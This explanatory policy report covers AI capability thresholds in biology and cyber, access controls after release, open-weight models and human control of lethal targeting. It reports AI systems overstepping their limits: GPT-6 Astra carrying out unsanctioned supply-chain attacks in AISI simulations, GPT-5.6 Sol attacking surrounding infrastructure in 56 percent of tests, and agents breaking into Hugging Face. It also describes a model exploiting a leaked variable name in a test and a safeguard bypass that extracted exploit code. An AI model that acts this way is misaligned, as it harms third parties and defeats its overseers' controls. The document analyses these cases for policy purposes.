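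Pass marks for more advanced abilities are less well supported. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction to look for its highest level of danger. It acknowledged that setting a mark was "difficult" for three of them, and chose those marks after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short on all four tests. It came closest on one with a mark of 0.600, where it scored 0.528, almost exactly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's score. On another, the better of two Astra versions scored 0.45 against a mark of 0.75.

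OpenAI also retired an older test after finding a leak in it. The test asked models to pick out working proteins from groups of five without telling them how many worked. Some early versions of the model inferred that only one did, because a variable name contained "single_true".

### The published levels and who applies them

OpenAI has two levels in each field. High means a model significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical means it creates a new kind of danger.

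| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention |
| Cyber | Automates entire operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Finds unknown flaws and builds working attacks for many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |

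Anthropic also has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. All three companies decide for themselves whether a model has reached a level.

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The group also weighs the quality of the tests and any other evidence, so a score above the threshold does not by itself determine the outcome. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outside evaluators can contribute results but have no vote.

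This discretion is useful when a test is poor. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that Astra achieved its highest score yet on one virology test, scored about the same as Sol on another, and scored lower than Sol on a third. No formula would combine those results well. But the same discretion lets a company explain away a result it dislikes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the current version, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment. The post's author was especially worried about the cyber thresholds and noted that the framework hardly describes the tests.

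### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model and compare them with people who have none. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this in a physical laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

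Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with a goal for each task but no instructions on how to reach it. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from. Two of the funders, including the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

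The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes among the people with models would have given them the higher rate.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. At the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

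They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks, in an analysis they designed after seeing the data. It suggests that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants who had models were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and people who used the models thought less of them as the weeks went on.

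### Why the interval settles no threshold

OpenAI's definition of High in biology requires "meaningful" help. Anyone applying the trial to that definition would have to decide how much help is meaningful and how much doubt to accept. The table shows what the pooled estimate implies for several possible answers, assuming that the estimate follows a log-normal distribution with the published interval. This assumption gives a probability of any benefit close to the 85.5 percent that Hong and colleagues report.

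| Uplift that counts as meaningful | Approximate probability that the true uplift is higher |
|---|---|
| Any increase | 85% |
| 1.5 times | 41% |
| 2 times | 13% |
| 3 times | 1% |

If the threshold is a doubling, a regulator who goes with the more likely answer would decide that the models had not crossed it, while one who wants the chance of a crossing to be below 5 percent would restrict them. Given the same trial results, the two would reach opposite decisions for any threshold between roughly 1.4 and 2.4 times.

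Both would give the same answer at a threshold of three times, but only for the models and people in the trial. Most of the models dated from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 arrived in the sixth week. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder. They also had at most a few hours of training in using a model, which may have reduced the benefit. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. It is better evidence that written tests overstate how much models help novices in practice, since the models already outperformed experts on several of those tests.

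Jackson and colleagues object that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right worry but give no number that anyone could enforce consistently. They describe proposals to replace these phrases with probabilities, so that a developer would have to pause or accept an audit once the estimated chance of serious harm passed a set limit. One method estimates risk by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm that follows.

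If 100 groups a year attempt an attack and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, one attack succeeds every ten years on average. A model that makes success 1.4 times as likely raises the rate to about one every seven years. If the model also doubles the number of groups that try, the rate rises to about one every three and a half years. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could not measure an increase in attempts, because they recruited and paid their participants.

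For rare attacks, however, probability estimates depend largely on expert judgement. Before the trial, subject-matter experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12 percent of participants would succeed without models and 27 percent with them. Their predicted success rates were far off, and they may also have misjudged how much the models helped. Stating a number would not make such guesses more accurate, but unlike the word "meaningful", it would let outsiders see what a developer had assumed and check it against later evidence.

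Waiting for better data could make the problem worse. Jackson and colleagues expect that as AI becomes part of ordinary work, it will be harder to find out what people can do without it. Trials with a control group may soon be the only way to establish that baseline.

### Ten attempts at a simulated network

Evaluators can test cyber capabilities more directly than biological ones, because a model can attack a simulated network without harming anyone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours by hand, according to Digital Today.

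AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on attacks of this kind by Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026. The model completed the whole simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version later completed it in 6 of 10. These counts come from the software site Tech Jack Solutions, which could not open AISI's page to confirm them.

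Ten attempts leave a great deal of uncertainty about a model's true success rate. The exact 95 percent interval for 3 successes consists of every rate that is reasonably compatible with that result. At the lower end, 3 or more successes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and at the upper end, 3 or fewer would:

P(3 or more successes in 10, if p = 0.067) = 0.025

P(3 or fewer successes in 10, if p = 0.652) = 0.025

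| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 6.7% to 65.2% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26.2% to 87.8% |

The intervals overlap heavily. If the newer version were no better than the older one, a difference at least this large would appear about 37 percent of the time. AISI would need 40 to 50 attempts with each version to have a good chance of confirming a real rise from 30 to 60 percent.

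For a threshold, though, the exact rate may matter less than the fact that the model succeeded at all, because an attacker who can keep retrying does not need a reliable tool. Even at 6.7 percent, the bottom of the first interval, 34 independent attempts would give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Reliability would matter more against a real company, where a failed attempt might alert someone. AISI's network had no active defences, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports, so the results show what a model can do when nobody is trying to stop it.

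Long simulations can also make progress look sudden. If a model had the same independent chance of success at each of the 32 steps, a 96.3 percent chance per step would let it complete the attack 30 percent of the time, and a 98.4 percent chance would double that to 60 percent. Real steps vary in difficulty, but small improvements can still greatly increase the rate of complete attacks, so a developer should start preparing safeguards before a model is just below a threshold.

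Short tasks may give less warning. AISI also has 95 narrow cyber tasks. For those at expert level, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates of 71.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview and 52.4 percent for the slightly older GPT-5.4. AISI says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both improved much faster than its earlier trend estimates predicted, but it could not tell whether a new trend had begun.

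### Astra's abilities and its conduct

The evidence on GPT-6 Astra is stronger because evaluators gave it many more tasks. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built around real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95 percent intervals are about 32 to 45 percent for Astra and about 11 to 20 percent for Sol, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

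In OpenAI's own tests, Astra got full marks for turning known software flaws into working attacks, but the company suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws during training. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra still did much better than Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes how the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into complete attacks.

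These results led OpenAI to announce on 1 September 2026 that Astra met the Critical threshold for cyber, the first model it had placed at that level. The definition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, and the published demonstrations cover only a few. OpenAI may have had further evidence, but the definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", so nobody outside the company can check the decision against it.

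AISI tested something different in September. Instead of asking what Astra could do when told to attack, it looked at whether the model would attack when nobody had asked. In its simulations, AISI found, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. (Such an attack tampers with software that other people will later install.)

OpenAI had reported the opposite pattern a few weeks earlier. It gave Astra and Sol very difficult hacking tasks and left them an opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. Both results could be correct because the two evaluations used different situations. Astra may have learned to respect the particular kind of boundary OpenAI tested.

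A capability threshold cannot resolve this disagreement, because it measures what a model can do and not how likely the model is to do it. But a more capable model with a harmful tendency could do more damage, even without a malicious user. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards at the Critical level against both misuse and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

### Acting when a company "cannot rule out" danger

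On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. The company also planned more testing before any release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Twenty-five days later, it decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening security, it would have developed a Critical model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

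The argument for precaution depends on how much harm each of two mistakes would do. A developer can restrict a harmless model, which delays useful work, or release a dangerous one without enough protection. If the second mistake would be 100 times as harmful as the first, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1 percent, and few tests can bring the estimated chance that low.

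Critics of precautionary classification can object that almost nothing can be ruled out. The phrase "cannot be ruled out" covers both a 1 in 10 chance and a 1 in 10 million chance, so a company could use it to restrict nearly any new model, or decline to use it when a release was commercially important. If every frontier model received the label, governments and customers could no longer use it to identify the models that needed special attention.

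OpenAI's treatment of biology shows how open the phrase is to interpretation. The company acted on doubt about cyber capability before it had finished testing, but for biology it compared Astra with marks it called preliminary and reported that the model was below them. It did not state how likely it was that better tests would have found a Critical capability. A developer could remove much of this ambiguity by publishing the probability at which it will treat a threshold as crossed and using the same figure whether or not a release is imminent.

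Precaution also works only if the developer knows what a classification requires. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI therefore had to work out what the Critical level required when it already had a model that might have reached it.

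### Why biology and cyber need different thresholds

The same cyber capability can be used to protect a system or to attack it. During OpenAI's tests, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in software that web browsers use, and the company began reporting them to the software's maintainers. An attacker who found the same flaws could have exploited them. Whether the capability helps defenders or attackers more depends largely on who gets it first and how quickly the flaws are fixed.

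AISI makes a similar point about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. As long as these models are less capable than the best closed ones, defenders have time to use the closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers can run an equally capable model without safeguards. A cyber threshold that kept a strong model from everyone would waste that time. It makes more sense for the threshold to trigger limits on who can use the model's most advanced abilities.

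Biological knowledge also has valuable uses, such as developing medicines, but defence is much slower than in cybersecurity. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, while a vaccine must be developed, tested and manufactured before anyone can distribute it. OpenAI's framework warns that society would have few safeguards against a new biological agent that killed many people and spread easily. Attackers would therefore have an advantage even if defenders had the same model.

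This difference justifies requiring safeguards in biology at a lower probability of danger. But it is not enough reason to withhold every model that knows biology, because the trial with novices found at most a modest benefit from models without classifiers.

The difference is also a reason not to use one general score for both fields. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose shared thresholds based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. AISI's view that recent cyber gains are partly a by-product of broader improvements in programming and autonomy gives some support to a general measure. But Astra solved more than twice as many of Irregular's cyber challenges as Sol, yet made no progress on the biological test where it came closest to the Critical mark. A threshold based on perplexity alone could not have reflected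 both results.

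## Keeping dangerous capabilities under control after release

Once a developer has judged a biological or cyber capability dangerous, the norm permits release only if someone controls its use. This means the developer knows who the users are, filters their requests and the model's answers, monitors for misuse, protects the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft, and can withdraw access. The other safeguards all fail some of the time, and the developer can correct a failure only if it can withdraw access.

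### What each control stops

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved defenders less restricted models for cybersecurity work. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) lists its conditions: proof of identity, secure accounts, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. From September 2026 individual users also needed a hardware security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful. Identity checks keep out people who need to stay anonymous. These measures also don't reveal what an approved user intends, or restrain a model that attacks something nobody asked it to attack, as AISI found Astra sometimes did in simulations.

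Filters work on individual exchanges. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. Because of this "safety margin", someone who gets slightly past the filter will usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic worries most about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and it concedes that probably no model can be made immune to jailbreaks.

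A wide margin mostly burdens legitimate users, because they send nearly all the requests. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99 percent of malicious requests but wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others. It would block about 100 harmless requests for every malicious one.

Developers also train the model to refuse. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried eight times would still have roughly an even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers and looks for abuse afterwards.

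Monitoring can catch a user whose requests look harmless one at a time. OpenAI examines more context for accounts it considers high-risk, and Astra refuses a broader range of requests from them. Monitoring comes too late if the first successful misuse does the damage, and it requires records that many businesses do not want to hand over. To address the second problem, Anthropic has a system in which business customers keep the records on their own cloud storage and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. This protects their secrets, but a company may then be investigating its own staff.

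Securing the weights prevents someone from taking the whole model and running it without the other controls. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of the model) among the measures for Astra. Encryption does not prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes distillation on an industrial scale, often through thousands of fake accounts, and warns that the copied abilities can reach the public without adequate safeguards.

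Withdrawing access from one person or from everyone stops further use, but it cannot recover an attack program or a laboratory protocol that a user has already obtained.

### Who can use Astra's strongest cyber functions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages from 3 September 2026. Organisations in Daybreak got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the general version reviews code for security flaws and writes patches but refuses more advanced requests, such as those for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attack works.

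Only a small group of "alpha testers" received the full cyber capabilities at first. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name them. It planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, the programme's lower tier, once it was confident that the model was well calibrated.

The higher tier, Daybreak Red, offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity. Before Astra's release, OpenAI compared the tiers on a test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system.

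| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the filters around Sol, but the model still refused nearly everything in this test because of its training. Admission to the Red tier made the real difference. Blue access to Astra still carries risk, because OpenAI used that access when it measured Astra's published success at turning software flaws into attacks. Each expansion of the Blue tier therefore gives more people some of the abilities that led to the model's Critical rating.

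On paper, Astra has all the controls that the norm requires. But the public cannot check how strictly OpenAI applies them, because OpenAI has not said who the testers are or what evidence would justify admitting more. It is reasonable to keep the names secret, since a list of companies with access would also be a list of targets, but that does not justify withholding the number of users or the criteria for admission. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to admit users, because, according to Fortune, it regards sales for cyber-defence as a critical source of revenue.

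Restrictions also hinder defenders. Many had already faced high refusal rates from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

### One model under two names

Anthropic gives different users the same model with different safeguards. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. If Fable's classifiers block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request instead. The user still gets some help, but no more than Opus 4.8 can provide.

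Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed in September. Fable 5.1 can look for software vulnerabilities, but Anthropic still redirects requests to write exploits or test a network by attacking it. It also redirects questions about research and development in the life sciences. Vetted users can apply for Mythos 5.1 through separate programmes for cybersecurity and biology. The biology programme relaxes only the safeguards relevant to biology, so the cybersecurity safeguards still apply to scientists who join it. This separation is sensible because vetting someone for one kind of work provides little evidence of their fitness for another.

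The boundary between the public and restricted versions has moved quickly. In June Anthropic's filters treated the search for vulnerabilities as ambiguous and blocked it, but by September the public could use Fable for it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. These changes probably reflect both better filters and pressure from frustrated customers. Anthropic commissioned outside tests of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and reported no critical jailbreak, which is some evidence that the company had not simply lowered its standards.

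A control should also be visible to the person it affects. Fable 5 originally had hidden limits aimed at people using it to develop competing models. Anthropic said that it would make the model less effective at such work without telling the user, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" and that it retreated within days of the launch. Hidden limits would also have damaged evaluation, because an outside tester could not have told a weak model from a restricted one.

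### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code to demonstrate an attack. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that the order barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

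The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Public access resumed the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

Anthropic argued that the bypass had added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. Anthropic also says that the Center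 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale when it made these claims, but outsiders could repeat its comparison with other models.

If the comparison is right, the suspension is poor evidence that Fable 5 was dangerous, but it is relevant to whether a release is under control. Anthropic could remove the model from every user at once only because it had not published the weights. But it had no way to apply a narrower restriction, so Americans lost a model that the order allowed them to use. The government acted through a legal order, so the episode is not an example of a company or state restraining itself under a norm.

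The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting one. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same things. If such a scale had existed in June, officials might have asked for a fix instead of a shutdown.

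### What is lost when a developer publishes the weights

Open-weight models are the hardest case for this norm because the developer gives up control on release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once people have copies, developers can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily. When AISI tested recent open models on cyber tasks, the models' safeguards barely interfered.

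A later joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI found the same thing about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that it helped develop exploits and carry out simulated attacks without objecting.

Governments have not closed the gap in oversight of open models. A voluntary White House framework reviews some closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A restriction that covers only closed models therefore works only until an open model matches their capabilities.

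### How much time a restriction buys

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The method favours open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of many resamples of the benchmark data. When Epoch required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months. Epoch also notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that closed laboratories do not always release their strongest models, which both suggest that the real gap is longer.

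AISI looked only at cyber capabilities and found in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The July range comes from GLM-5.2, an open model by the Chinese company Z.ai. On short tasks, it matched a closed model released four months earlier, and on simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. In its own assessment, CAISI also matched GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it.

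Suppose that open models are exempt from the norm and the lag stays constant. For a closed model released on 3 September 2026, as Astra was, the estimates imply these dates for an open equivalent:

| Estimate | Lag | Open equivalent arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, general ability (May) | 4 months | Early January 2027 |
| Epoch, stricter test (May) | 6 months | Early March 2027 |
| AISI, cyber (July) | 4 to 7 months | Early January to early April 2027 |

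Defenders do not get all of this time. If L is the lag and v is how long a defender waits for approval to use the restricted model, the time left to prepare is:

preparation time = L − v

A hospital that waits two months for approval would have two months left on the shortest estimate and five on the longest, so slow vetting can use up much of the restriction's benefit.

Results for open models released after July favour the upper end of AISI's range. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was closing in on American models. In October, however, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it six to seven months behind on cyber, and Kimi K3 also trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

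The lag may also vary with how fast the frontier moves. AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict when open models would match the large jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. GLM-5.3 arrived four months later, in August. If Epoch counted its six to seven months back from that release, GLM-5.3 had reached roughly the closed frontier of January or February, before the jump. A policy based on a four-month lag would have been too pessimistic in this case, but six or seven months is still little time to repair the software of hospitals, banks and power companies.

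Finding a flaw is only part of that work, because the fix must also reach users. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users in an update. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Software companies will have to distribute fixes faster as open models improve, even if restrictions on closed models work perfectly.

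### The case for open models

Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Papadatos is probably right about organisations with few technical staff. Hugging Face is close to the best case for defence because it has expertise in running AI models.

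Openness also supports research and privacy. AISI uses model weights in some of its safety work, and users who run a model privately do not have to send data to its developer. Open models can also be cheaper to run, which benefits attackers as much as defenders. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed models it was measured against.

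The argument from independence became much harder to dismiss after the suspension of Fable 5, when businesses outside the United States lost a product overnight because of a dispute between an American company and its government. Mythos 5.1 was still limited to US organisations at its launch. Z.ai, by contrast, advertised GLM-5.2 as having "no regional limits", as quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. A government that depends on foreign models has good reason to want one that nobody can switch off, but for the same reason nobody can recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous. No safeguard on the model resolves this conflict, so the practical proposals limit which models become open, what they learn, or what people can do with their help.

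### Compromises and who loses access

| Measure | Who loses access |
|---|---|
| Tiered access to closed models | People who cannot pass the vetting, and sometimes whole countries |
| Staged release of open weights | Everyone outside the test group, until the final stage |
| Marginal-risk test | Users of the first open model to go well beyond existing tools |
| Filtering of training data | Specialists who need the removed knowledge from that model |
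| Screening of DNA orders | Customers who cannot show a legitimate reason for an order |

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, then published them under a permissive licence. This staged release allowed time for testing and some repairs. But two weeks is less than an eighth of even a four-month lag, and after publication Z.ai had no more control than if it had released the weights at once. A staged release satisfies the norm only if the developer is prepared to stop when a stage goes badly.

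A marginal-risk test asks how much a release would add to what people can already do with other tools. Anthropic used this reasoning about the Amazon report, and it avoids punishing a developer for freely available information. Its weakness is that the baseline rises with each release. If the test allows each new model to raise an attacker's chance of success by 10 percent over existing models, seven releases in a row could nearly double it, even though each one passed. Regulators could prevent this by fixing the baseline, as OpenAI does when it compares a model's help with biological threats to that of the tools available in 2021.

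Filtering removes dangerous material from the training data, so the model has less to reveal even if someone removes its refusals. This makes it one of the few safeguards that could survive open release. It seems better suited to biology, where a developer can leave out specialised papers and keep most of the science. Cyber skill is harder to separate from programming. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and described its cyber capabilities as "emergent", a result of further training aimed largely at coding. Further training also limits filtering in any field, because anyone who holds the weights can train the model on the material that the developer left out.

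One control outside the model is screening by the companies that make custom DNA for laboratories. They can compare each order with genetic sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. This screening works the same way whether the customer had help from a closed model, an open model or a textbook.

Screening is effective only if nearly all suppliers take part, because a buyer can otherwise order from one that does not screen. It works better against known threats than new ones, which may not resemble anything on a list. It therefore suits OpenAI's High level in biology, which concerns known threats, better than the Critical level. Screening is a modest burden on legitimate users compared with withholding a model. Most established laboratories can explain an order, though independent researchers and new companies may face delays or refusals.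 Cyberattacks have no equivalent safeguard because they need no physical ingredient that a supplier could refuse to sell.

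## Keeping a responsible person behind life-or-death decisions

The norm on lethal decisions binds armed forces more than AI developers. It requires a person to be accountable for every decision to kill, no matter how much of the work software does. A developer can withdraw access to a model after something goes wrong, but an army cannot undo a strike, so the person has to exercise control beforehand. Many people and programs are now involved in a strike, which makes it hard to tell which step is the decision.

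### One strike from nomination to impact

Suppose that an army is looking for rocket launchers and software flags a truck in drone footage.

| Step | What software may do | Where a person may intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Flag the truck from images, phone signals and past movements | An analyst can discard the flag |
| Identification | Score how closely the truck matches a known launcher | An analyst can check a source that the software did not use |
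| Ranking | Place the truck in a list of targets | A planner can reorder the list or drop the truck |
| Harm estimate | Predict how many civilians the explosion would hurt | A legal adviser can object that the harm would be excessive |
| Approval | Present a summary and suggest a weapon | A commander can refuse, delay or ask for more evidence |
| Flight | Guide the weapon to the truck, or search an area for anything like it | An operator can abort if the radio link works and there is time |
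| Assessment | Compare images from before and after | An investigator can examine the records and stop similar attacks |

An early mistake affects every later step. If the software mistakes a water tanker for a launcher, the ranking and the harm estimate both rest on that error. The commander has authority over the whole strike but knows only what the earlier steps passed on, which may be just a tidy summary. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues for treating this "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

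### Weapons that choose and software that recommends

The U.S. Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, a missile that searches an area and picks out a truck to strike is autonomous, because no operator has to intervene after launch. A missile that flies to a truck an operator has selected is semi-autonomous. Software that only nominates or ranks targets is called decision support, and most rules on autonomous weapons don't cover it.

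Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse these categories and that this can lead to dangerous oversights. Sometimes the only difference is a software setting. A ship's defensive gun may wait for permission in one mode and fire by itself in another, and an outside observer couldn't tell which mode the crew had chosen.

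Whether software recommends a target or attacks it may make no difference to the people targeted. If a commander approves every recommendation, the software has in effect selected the targets. The *HALO Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Senate, would therefore cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to generate, prioritise or recommend targets, as well as those that use it to attack them.

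### Why a person in the loop may not be in control

A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot fire until that person acts. The Pentagon has never required this, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the policy's 2023 revision. Even a strict requirement would only ensure that a person acts before the weapon fires. For meaningful human control, that person also needs enough information, time and authority to change the outcome.

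The person responsible for a decision may lack information, authority or time. A reviewer who sees only a score and a blurred photograph lacks information, and a junior officer whose superiors punish refusals lacks authority. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had very little time to question the classification, and the battery shot down the jet, killing both people aboard.

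In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven replaced the image of a human "in the loop" with two conditions for control. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter morally to the people in charge, so that it holds fire when they would want it to. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. A rushed reviewer who approves whatever appears on the screen does not meet the tracing condition.

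Under the two conditions, an officer can also keep control without approving each shot separately. An officer who switches on an interceptor for ten minutes over empty sea, knowing what it will fire at, may have more control than one who approves a hundred strikes in an afternoon.

### How readily people defer to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over other evidence. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested it in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw a quick series of aerial images, each marked as enemy or civilian. They then had to remember how one image had been marked and decide whether to fire. Before they made their final choice, a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision about 58 percent of the time in one experiment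 and 67 percent in another, although they would have done better by ignoring it.

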